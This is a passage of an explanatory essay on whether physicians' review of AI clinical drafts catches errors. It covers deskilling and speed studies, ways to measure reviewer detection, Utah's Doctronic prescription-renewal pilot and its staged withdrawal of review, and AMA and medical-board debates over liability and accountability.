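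Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced this kind of AI at the end of 2021. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Afterward, the centers' doctors used AI in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

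The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of centers without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The centers' workload rose from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI, and critics have pointed out that tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

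The examinations *with* AI are a further reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' rate without AI a few months earlier, although randomized trials have generally found that this technology raises detection. Unless the AI was harmful from the start, this suggests that the later examinations were harder or more rushed, which would also have lowered the rate in those done without AI.

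Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill practiced thousands of times. The doctors may instead have changed a habit, for example by searching less actively because they were used to a marker appearing on the screen. Such a habit could form quickly and might be easier to reverse.

The study is therefore a reasonable warning and not much more. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how well both groups perform without it. For diagnosis, the concern extends to doctors who never acquired the skill. Most of today's reviewers learned to take a patient's history by doing it thousands of times, but a doctor who starts out approving AI drafts may not know which question is missing.

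### Speed has its own rewards

Cigna gave its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases each had handled. The company may be right that it never rewarded them for denying claims, but counting cases can encourage speed even if nobody's pay depends on the count. The fastest decision at Cigna was to deny the claim, whereas for a doctor reviewing AI drafts it would be to approve the draft.

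In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015), five radiologists reported CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their usual speed and at about twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at their usual speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was a small pilot, but four of the five radiologists did worse at the faster speed.

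Payment can have the same effect as an instruction to hurry. If a telehealth company paid doctors a fixed fee for each draft they reviewed, a doctor who spent one minute on each would earn five times as much per hour as one who spent five. Editing a draft also takes longer than approving it, and the overseers in the guardrailed AMIE trial found editing tiring. Under a fixed fee, doctors would also earn less per hour on drafts that needed rewriting.

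An hourly wage removes that incentive, but patients are still waiting. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes scholar Price's argument that rushed health systems, especially poorly funded ones, leave little room for the careful oversight that current rules rely on. Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, so that overseeing AI doesn't crowd out their other work or leave them with a task they are likely to fail at. A limited role might mean checking every draft for warning signs and missed emergencies, without also editing the text for billing.

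### One error a day

If a physician reviews 100 drafts a day from an AI that is wrong in 1% of cases, the drafts will include one error a day on average. If errors occur independently, more than a third of days will have none. Over 20 working days, the physician will review 2,000 drafts, of which about 20 will be wrong.

The table shows what happens at different detection rates. For simplicity, it assumes that the physician never rejects or changes a correct draft.

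| Share of errors caught | Errors caught in a month | Errors missed | Drafts approved unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 99.1% |
| 70% | 14 | 6 | 99.3% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 99.5% |
| 15% | 3 | 17 | 99.85% |
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The radiologists in the screening clinic caught 70% of the cancers. The junior clinicians who looked for GPT-4o's hallucinations in the study described earlier caught about 15% of them. At that rate, a reviewing doctor would approve wrong advice for 17 patients a month and find a mistake only about once in seven working days.

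To a manager who sees only approval rates, these reviewers look almost the same. The best approves 99.1% of drafts and the one who reads nothing approves 100%. An approval rate of 99.85% could come from a reviewer who catches 3 of 20 errors in 2,000 drafts, or from a perfect reviewer and a better AI that made only 3 errors in 2,000 drafts. The approval rate depends on both the AI and the reviewer, so the manager can't use it to judge either one alone.

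A lower approval rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. If the reviewer who catches 15% of the errors also rewrites 2% of the correct drafts for no good reason, the approval rate falls to about 97.9%. That reviewer now looks the most attentive of all but misses as many errors as before.

Improving the AI makes the problem harder to see. If the AI were wrong in 0.1% of cases, there would be about two errors a month, and a reviewer who caught half would find one. Even an excellent reviewer would then change very few outcomes. A fair test of whether a review is nominal therefore measures what the reviewer does when the draft is wrong.

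### How to tell whether anyone is checking

The easiest evidence to collect is the time doctors spend on each case, which the software can record automatically. At five minutes each, 100 drafts take 8 hours and 20 minutes, so a clinic that asks for 100 a day and gives its doctors breaks can expect them to spend less than that on each draft. At Cigna's reported speed, all 100 would take two minutes. It also helps to record whether the doctor opened the transcript and whether approvals come in bursts.

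Managers can use review times to identify reviews that were too short to be real. A longer time doesn't prove that a review was careful, since a doctor may leave the screen open while answering the phone. If managers announce a three-minute minimum, many reviews will probably last just over three minutes.

Planted test cases measure detection directly. The clinic adds drafts with known mistakes to the doctor's queue, counts how many the doctor catches, and blocks all the planted drafts from reaching patients. Airports do something similar by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real luggage.

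Estimating a doctor's detection rate takes a fair number of planted cases. At one per working day, a month produces about 20. If the doctor catches 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to distinguish a poor reviewer from a fairly good one. If the doctor still catches half after five months and 100 cases, the interval narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. Pooling results from several doctors gives a faster estimate for the clinic, but not for any individual doctor.

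One planted error a day would also double the number of errors the physician sees. That should weaken the prevalence effect, especially if the physician learns after each case whether they caught the error. So the test may improve the review as well as measure it. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's own, including its omissions, or physicians will learn to find the wrong kind. The best errors to plant are probably real ones that the clinic discovered too late.

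In a blind second review, another doctor checks some of the same cases without knowing what the first one decided. This can uncover mistakes that nobody thought to plant. It also shows how often the first doctor made a good draft worse, which planted errors can't show. Ideally the second doctor works from the transcript before seeing the AI's draft, because a persuasive draft could mislead both doctors.

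The overlap between the two doctors gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first finds 10 errors in a month's drafts, the second also finds 10, and 5 of these are the same. The first doctor caught 5 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 50%, and so about 20 errors in total. Between them the doctors found 15, leaving about 5 that neither noticed. In general, if the doctors find *x* and *y* errors and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

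*xy*/*m*.

Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the doctors miss errors independently, but subtle mistakes are hard for both of them to catch, so the true number of missed errors is probably higher than the estimate.

When errors are rare, second reviewers must check many drafts to find one error. A random 5% sample of the month's 2,000 drafts would contain only about one. A clinic could get more from the same effort by oversampling cases with dangerous symptoms, but the sample would then no longer represent the whole queue. Planting cases with known errors is a more efficient way to measure physicians' attention, and a small second review can then check that those errors are realistic.

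It is unclear how many hospitals collect any of this. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none that described a formal system for continuing clinician oversight, although nearly all had involved doctors during development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, so the claim is secondhand. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on the same subject in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, but Yesil doesn't identify theirs as the source.

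Even if the count is right, it covers only what the 12 studies reported, and a hospital might have monitored its system without mentioning it in a paper about the software's accuracy. Twelve deployments are also a small share of the AI in use. The finding would be more worrying if someone asked the hospitals directly and got the same result.

Published advice on monitoring covers only part of what is needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that nominal human involvement is not enough when clinicians can't reliably detect errors, lack time or face too many recommendations. It suggests tracking override rates, meaning how often people change or reject what the AI proposes. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests tracking both override rates and the time each procedure takes. But an override rate is the approval rate subtracted from 100%, so it doesn't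 show whether doctors would notice a wrong draft.

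## Utah's prescription pilot: withdrawing review in stages

When a doctor's approval almost never changes anything, a regulator can try to improve the review or stop requiring it. Utah is testing a cautious form of the second option. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which an AI system from the telehealth company Doctronic renews prescriptions. At first a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If the AI does well, doctors will check its renewals only after it sends them, and later they will check only a sample.

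The AI may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not start or change a treatment. Renewing prescriptions is a much narrower task than diagnosis, so it is a sensible one for learning how to withdraw human review.

### How the AI handles a request

The pilot runs in Utah's regulatory sandbox, a program that lets the state suspend particular rules while a company tests a new product. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the title calls it a draft, all the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. Doctronic began renewing prescriptions that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026).

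Suppose a woman has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens an account, proves her identity and photographs the label on her old bottle. The software matches the name on the label to hers and checks Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

Otherwise, the AI asks why she takes lisinopril, whether it is working, what side effects she has had and what else she takes. It also asks about allergies, recent illness and any blood tests the drug requires. Then it either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and her pharmacist can refer the renewal to one. Medical Economics (2026) reports that a renewal costs $4 and that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit with a physician.

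The list of permitted medicines has about 190 entries, including common drugs for diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances, but some of the drugs are riskier than lisinopril. Apixaban, for example, prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding.

### Three phases and a changed count

The agreement withdraws review in three phases:

- **Phase One:** for the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
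- **Phase Two:** for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and doctors review every one afterward.
- **Phase Three:** doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter.

The signed agreement sets the first stage of review at 250 patients overall, but Medical Economics reported in January that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The law firm Dinsmore gave the same per-class rule in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

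The state's AI office has since explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the pilot originally advanced after 250 prescriptions in total, but that an amendment now requires 250 within each medication group. The early reports therefore described a stricter rule than the contract contained at the time, though that rule now applies. A group that reaches 250 still needs the office's approval to move to the next stage.

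The amendment could make Phase One much longer. The agreement sorts the permitted drugs into at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the medication groups match those classes, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance. The office has not made clear whether Phase Two's requirement of 1,000 reviews also applies to each group.

### Results from the first year

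About three months after the launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its doctors and the AI above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

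In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review its recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9% the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

Doctronic also quotes a figure of 97%. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a second doctor looked at the renewals that the first had questioned, and in most cases thought the extra information unnecessary. The 97% is the share of recommended renewals that either doctor approved. Together, the percentages imply roughly this for every 100 cases:

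| AI's decision | Doctors' opinion | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought the AI overly cautious | 9 |

Both figures, 91% and 97%, are accurate, but the second review could only raise the score because the second doctor never saw the renewals that the first had approved. If second doctors had also read those renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the AI's recommended renewals. The system's score could then be 83%, 91% or 97%, depending on how the state combined the doctors' opinions.

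The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained more recent data, through September, from the state, and the radio station KUER published them on October 22 in *Utah's AI prescription pilot mindset is more tech bro than doctor, critics say*. According to the summary in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), patients made 2,317 refill requests and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, there were safety concerns and both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

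Six hundred is about 26% of 2,317, far below the 72% of cases in which the AI had recommended renewal earlier in the year. The two percentages probably measure different things. Some patients may have given up during the identity check, for example, or asked for a medicine that was not on the list. Nonalgorithmic gives no breakdown of the remaining requests, so it isn't clear whether the AI was escalating more cases or most requests ended before it made a recommendation.

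If the 13 disputed renewals were among those 600 or so, both doctors objected to at least 2.2% of them. This is close to the 3% that neither doctor approved in the May results. In Phase One a doctor can stop a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so these objections don't mean that 13 patients were harmed. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events.

Under the original rule, the pilot could have qualified to leave Phase One after 250 renewals in total, fewer than half of the 600 in the September data. The amendment applies that threshold to each group separately, and 600 renewals are enough for at most two groups to reach it, assuming that only renewals the AI completed count.

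In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after it began, and the office's FAQ doesn't mention any group that has moved past that phase. The first 12-month term ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic described the service as still available in November, which suggests that the state let it continue.

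### What 250 reviews can show

If doctors reviewed 250 renewals and found nothing wrong, the rule of three would put the true error rate below about 1.2%. After another 1,000 clean reviews, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. At that rate, a service that handled 100,000 renewals a year could still issue up to 240 bad ones.

In the actual reviews, doctors have not approved every renewal the AI recommended. If 3% of the AI's recommended renewals get neither doctor's approval, a batch of 250 will contain seven or eight of them. The state therefore needs to decide how much disagreement it will accept. The agreement lists how often the AI and doctors agree as a benchmark but sets no passing rate. For newer pilots in which an AI makes a diagnosis, the state requires at least 95%. By that standard, Doctronic would fail with 91% and pass with 97%.

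A group total can also hide poor performance on one drug. The cardiovascular class has dozens of medicines. If most of the 250 renewals were for a few popular ones, doctors might review only five for hydralazine, a less common blood pressure drug. Five reviews without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%.

Phase Two may protect patients better than it first appears, because doctors still read every renewal. Most of these drugs treat chronic conditions, so a doctor who spots a problem the next day can usually phone the patient before the problem does much harm. That call helps less if the patient takes apixaban and has already started to bleed.

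In Phase Three, doctors review only 10% of renewals. At that rate, they would on average have seen about one of the 13 disputed renewals. The pilot completed only 600 renewals in nine months, or about 67 a month, so a 10% sample would be about seven a month. If one renewal in 100 were unsafe, a year of such samples would have about a 55% chance of including an unsafe one, and a doctor would still have to recognize it. While the service is this small, the state would learn more from reviewing a fixed number of renewals each month than from reviewing a fixed percentage.

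Doctronic may also change the AI between phases. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors thought 31% of the escalations were overly cautious. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but a system that approves more readily may make mistakes that the earlier version avoided. The earlier reviews would then be weaker evidence of its safety. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious. The office could require Doctronic to test each new version, before release, on requests that doctors have already judged, and could return a drug group to Phase One if the results are worse.

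### Agreement is not the same as correctness

Doctronic's own physicians made the judgments behind the May results. They have a professional interest in stopping a dangerous renewal, but their employer benefits when they agree with its product. They may also have automation bias, like the doctors in the experiments described earlier. The state could test for this by sending mock requests with a planted problem, such as a patient on apixaban who mentions black stools.

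*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck the state prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is fair, because an AI can't be expected to satisfy every doctor when doctors themselves disagree. But it measures only consistency, so it can miss errors that the AI and the doctors share. If doctors tend to renew a drug without checking the patient's kidney function, an AI that does the same will agree with them and be wrong about the same patients.

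Doctronic's evidence from before the pilot also mostly measured agreement between the AI and clinicians. In its proposal, the company cited its own study of 500 telehealth urgent care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old treatment is no longer appropriate.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, criticized the thin evidence behind the pilot and objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. The state has since begun one. Nonalgorithmic reports that the evaluation relies on ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. These clinicians may well be more impartial than the company's doctors, but if they judge each case only from what the AI collected, they can't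 discover what it missed.

### Records that neither the AI nor the doctor sees

Jaiswal and colleagues raised this problem in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026), writing that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." According to Nonalgorithmic, they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system has access to a patient's laboratory results or a physician's notes.

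The state had conceded much of this in May. The AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares a Surescripts record, which shows what a pharmacy dispensed, with the full record at a patient's usual clinic. The clinic's record might show that a patient's kidneys are failing, which matters for the diabetes drug metformin, or that someone who takes an antidepressant has a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. It might also show that a specialist has stopped a drug, although the old prescription still looks active.

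A reviewing doctor can partly make up for missing records. For example, a doctor who knows that the thyroid drug levothyroxine requires blood tests can notice that there is no recent result and ask for one. Doctors often did this in the 9% of renewals they questioned. But a doctor has no particular reason to suspect bipolar disorder if the patient doesn't mention the diagnosis. The doctor and the AI may then both approve the renewal, and the case will count as agreement.

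The predictable gaps are also the easiest to turn into rules. If doctors keep asking for the same test before renewing a drug, Doctronic can program the AI to escalate any renewal where the result is missing. This would be one of the best uses of Phase One, since the doctors' objections would improve the checks that remain after they stop reviewing every case.

The memorandum proposes some rules of this kind. Before a patient could renew apixaban, the AI would have to ask about signs of bleeding, and current lab results would have to be on file. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the memorandum's claim that the list excludes drugs that require routine lab monitoring. The list also includes levothyroxine, and the office wanted blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

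The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record, but feared this would shut out people with no regular doctor. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth visit, and ask those who refuse for a reason. For patients who share their records, Doctronic could have the AI decide without the record, then have an independent doctor read it and see how often it changes the decision. This would measure the effect of the missing record, which agreement rates can't do, although patients who share their records might differ from those who refuse.

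### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

In an April 20 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works. It warned that patients who keep refilling without such an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

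The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that practicing specialists had vetted the plan, that the AI handles only existing prescriptions, and that patients must still see a clinician at regular intervals. Their main reason for letting the pilot continue was that a doctor was reviewing every refill. This was a good defense of Phase One, but not of the later phases, whose purpose is to remove that review.

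The May memorandum makes the stronger argument that ordinary renewals are less careful than the board's letter implies. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose earlier records they don't have. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of many medicines without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

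The office also acknowledges the weakness in these comparisons. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency physician can examine them. Old records matter most in long-term treatment, because the doctor needs to know what has changed since the last visit.

Delay can also be dangerous, because a patient whose blood pressure medicine runs out may miss doses for weeks while waiting for an appointment. According to one estimate in the memorandum, about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to people not taking medicines as prescribed.

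That last number is a poor guide to how many deaths this service could prevent. People skip medicines because of side effects, cost or doubts about whether they need them, and a quicker renewal helps only some of them. Gerke and colleagues, in a *New England Journal of Medicine* commentary excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, question whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem. Drug Topics (2026) adds that the pilot may exclude patients who are uncomfortable with technology. The pilot also does little for someone who learns at the pharmacy counter that a prescription has expired.

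Mello warns that automated renewals could remove a reason to see a doctor, because many physicians use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a checkup. The pilot's limit on repeat renewals should reduce this risk. But when the state reported on the first three months, it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. The argument that faster access outweighs the risks is plausible but still untested.

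The pilot continued despite the criticism, but the state changed it. Besides adding the new count for each group, the state removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a headache drug, and set up a working group with the medical board. Leaving the board out at first looks like a mistake, since its members had practical knowledge that the designers could have used before the launch.

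### Who is answerable for a renewal

Jaiswal and colleagues point out that when a doctor wrongly renews a medicine, responsibility can be traced to a named clinician with a license, a licensing board and a malpractice insurer. In their account, as Nonalgorithmic summarizes it, automated renewal spreads responsibility across five parties: the company that built the AI, the state agency that authorized it, the pharmacy, the patient who agreed to the terms of service, and a contracted doctor who reviewed only earlier requests.

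Utah maintains that a licensed doctor remains responsible. Every prescription bears a doctor's name, companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and patients keep their legal remedies. But the agreement protects some of those doctors from professional discipline. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce specified conduct rules against a doctor who relied on the AI and served only as the named prescriber, so long as the doctor did not deal directly with the patient or another clinician.

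The doctor is less involved in the decision with each phase. In Phase One the doctor approves each renewal, and in Phase Two a doctor reads it afterward. In Phase Three the doctor named on the prescription may never have seen the request, and so might be unable to tell a patient why the AI renewed the medicine.

Doctronic's terms of service made the problem worse. In its memorandum, the office cited a clause that said the company could not be liable for medical malpractice and another that capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. In August, however, Jaiswal and colleagues reported terms that denied a doctor-patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

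The agreement also excuses Doctronic from the usual telehealth duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. The company promised to log every decision point, which should help state investigators, but an injured patient might still struggle to find out what the AI asked and what it overlooked.

### Why diagnosis is harder to release from review

Renewing a prescription is a good candidate for earned autonomy because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment. The AI can only renew or escalate, and escalation is usually safe. Doctors can also list in advance most of the questions and tests that matter for each drug.

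A diagnostic AI lacks most of these advantages. It has to choose among many possible conditions, including some that rarely appear during testing. It also decides which questions to ask, and a reviewer may not notice if it leaves one out.

Diagnoses are also harder to group than prescriptions. Doctronic's software can identify the drug group from the label on the bottle before it makes any decision. Suppose a clinic wanted to stop reviewing migraine diagnoses after the AI had made 250 correct ones. The AI would first have to recognize which headaches were migraines, and the dangerous error would be to classify bleeding in the brain as a migraine. The clinic could group cases by symptom instead, but 250 headache cases might not include any with bleeding in the brain.

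Utah has imposed stricter rules where an AI diagnoses. In October 2026 the state opened a path for an AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes it as the first state-regulated path for initial AI prescriptions. Two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy, whereas Doctronic's Phase One requires only one.

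The company, Nolla Health, can apply to move to weekly retrospective review only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. A hard stop is a condition that must block the AI from prescribing, such as pregnancy. In the last stage, doctors check at least 10% of cases each month. A severe adverse event at any stage returns the whole service to full review. Doctronic's signed agreement has no such automatic return, although the state can end the pilot at any time.

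These rules suit acne because the AI can treat only adults without severe disease, and only with low-risk creams and gels. Acne is usually visible, and a wrong first treatment is rarely dangerous. Chest pain or a new headache is a much harder problem. Screening patients beforehand may not help enough, since two patients the Beth Israel study meant to exclude still reached AMIE.

A clinic withdrawing review of a diagnostic AI in stages might do better to end review for particular steps in care than for whole conditions. Once a doctor has confirmed a diagnosis, the AI could arrange a routine repeat blood test or renew a stable treatment without approval, while the doctor still approves every new diagnosis. This would save less time than full autonomy, but the clinic would know which cases qualified before the AI acted.

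## Who answers for the decision

When a doctor approves an AI's draft and the advice harms the patient, the patient can complain to the board that licenses the doctor and can sue for malpractice. If no doctor approved the advice, it isn't obvious how the patient could do either. Many people want a doctor to keep the final say, even if the AI is better at diagnosis, so that somebody answers for the decision.

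The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, has two aims that can conflict. It wants doctors to stay in charge of medical AI, and it wants the law to stop holding them liable for failures they could not have prevented.

### What the AMA wants

In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that keep AI under physician oversight, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). In November the AMA added that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. A resolution before the AMA in March had proposed model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The federation represents the state boards that license and discipline doctors. The resolution cited an article about Doctronic.

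Refusing to license AI would do little to restrict a service like Doctronic's, where every renewal already carries a licensed doctor's name. It would matter more if a company wanted its AI to practice on its own authority. The AMA may accept AI with less authority than that. *Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) describes a separate AMA framework for agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. Letting AI earn authority resembles Utah's staged withdrawal of review, but it leaves open how much authority an unlicensed system could ever have.

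At the end of October the AMA published a liability framework that assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the healthcare organizations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from AI harm when so much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Under such a clause, one party to a contract agrees to cover the other's legal losses, so a hospital could have to pay for a defect in software it bought.

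*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how the AMA turned much of this into requests for legislation in November. Developers would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that required doctors to use a particular product would answer for its harmful errors. If doctors used AI products as intended, the law would protect them from liability for injuries the products caused.

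### What changes from the 2024 rule

In its April 2024 guidance, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, the Federation of State Medical Boards held that the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI and should be accountable for any harm that results. Under the guidance, a physician who chooses to use AI also accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

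Suppose a hospital requires its doctors to use an AI that drafts treatment plans. The AI relies on an old kidney test and recommends too high a dose, and a doctor approves the plan. The FSMB's rule holds the doctor responsible for the resulting harm. The AMA's proposals would instead hold the hospital or the developer responsible, provided the doctor had used the product properly. Bettelheim reports that the AMA has raised a similar case, in which the AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the physician may be unable to verify.

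The FSMB's guidance treats AI as a tool that a doctor chooses to use. That description fit much of medical AI in 2024, but it fits poorly when an employer chooses the software, sets the number of drafts per day and decides what appears on the screen.

The two positions could coexist because state boards decide whether a doctor keeps a license, while courts decide who compensates the patient. A board could discipline a doctor for signing drafts unread even if a court made the developer pay. For now, the AMA's framework has no legal force, and the FSMB's guidance is advice to the boards.

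The AMA's proposal also depends heavily on what it means to use a product "as intended". A developer could write instructions that tell doctors to verify every statement in a draft against the patient's full record. A doctor with five minutes per draft could not follow them, and so might lose the protection in most of the cases where it was needed. A workable law would have to take into account whether the hospital gave the doctor enough time to follow the instructions.

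The AMA has an interest in a policy that preserves doctors' authority and reduces their liability. That is a reason to examine its argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The argument from accountability

The case for requiring a doctor's approval has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone must answer for a medical decision.
2. Only a person or an institution can answer for it.
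3. Answering for a decision requires real power to refuse it.
4. Therefore, a physician must approve the AI's decisions.

Whether someone must answer for a decision depends on what answering involves. An injured patient may want money, an explanation, or assurance that the same thing won't happen to anyone else, and these can come from different sources. Compensation doesn't require an individual to blame. New Zealand, for example, compensates people injured by medical treatment without making them prove fault. But somebody still has to find out what went wrong and have the authority to fix it, and a patient should not have to accept "the software decided" as an explanation.

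Under the law today, only people and institutions can answer for a decision. An AI owns nothing, so it can't pay damages, and it has no license to lose. It can produce an explanation, but the explanation may not describe how it reached its conclusion. Its developer can correct it, which is an important part of accountability, but then the developer is answering for the decision, not the AI.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard defend a stronger version of this claim in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (October 2026). According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. They think the doctor's lasting role is to take responsibility for the risk of acting under uncertainty and to answer for the outcome. They argue that a clinician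 who expects to answer for the outcome weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

Parsons and Rodman's argument is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. A person either has stomach cancer or doesn't, but there may be no single correct way to treat a frail 85-year-old who has it. One patient will accept a risky operation for a chance of a longer life, and another would rather stay at home. Guidelines come from studies of patients who may be younger and healthier, so good doctors sometimes depart from them. Parsons and Rodman want somebody to answer for that choice.

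AMA chief executive John Whyte makes a similar distinction, saying that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). He was replying to the *JAMA* essay by Emanuel and colleagues, which predicted that AI alone would often outperform doctors who use it.

Neither argument shows that the doctor weighs a patient's circumstances better than an AI could. An AI can ask the 85-year-old what matters most to her and spend an hour on the conversation. The choice between a longer life and a quieter one is also hers to make. It is also unclear whether having something to lose improves decisions. Fear of a lawsuit can make doctors more careful, but it can also lead them to order tests that protect themselves more than their patients.

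Parsons and Rodman also set conditions that asynchronous oversight often fails to meet. They say ownership is real only if the clinician still reasons about the decision and has a stake in the outcome, and they value the care that comes from expecting to see the patient again. The doctor who reviewed Amy Zhang's case in the guardrailed AMIE trial read a transcript and edited a message. In a real service built that way, the doctor might never meet the patient or learn what happened to her. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a doctor who knows the patient than for one who reviews drafts for strangers.

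The premise about power to refuse is the hardest to dispute, and it counts against many existing forms of review. A Cigna medical director could have declined to sign a batch of denials, but could not have found a reason to without opening the files. Real power to refuse requires information, enough time, the ability to recognize a bad draft, and an employer who doesn't punish doctors for rejecting one. If the AI is much better at diagnosis than the doctor, the doctor may have full formal authority to reject its drafts but still be unable to recognize the bad ones.

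Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that some person or institution must have the power to refuse, not that it must be a physician or that a physician must approve each case. A hospital can refuse by switching the AI off, limiting it to certain conditions or rejecting an update. Medical laboratories already work roughly this way. Software releases many routine blood results without anyone reviewing each one, under rules the laboratory has tested, and the laboratory's director is responsible for their quality.

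Laboratories can check a machine's accuracy by regularly running samples with known values. Clinics lack a comparably good way to detect a failing AI, because they often don't learn the correct diagnosis for weeks. Until they have one, there is a practical case for doctors reviewing individual drafts. But that case depends on whether doctors catch errors, so accountability alone can't support it.

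### The moral crumple zone

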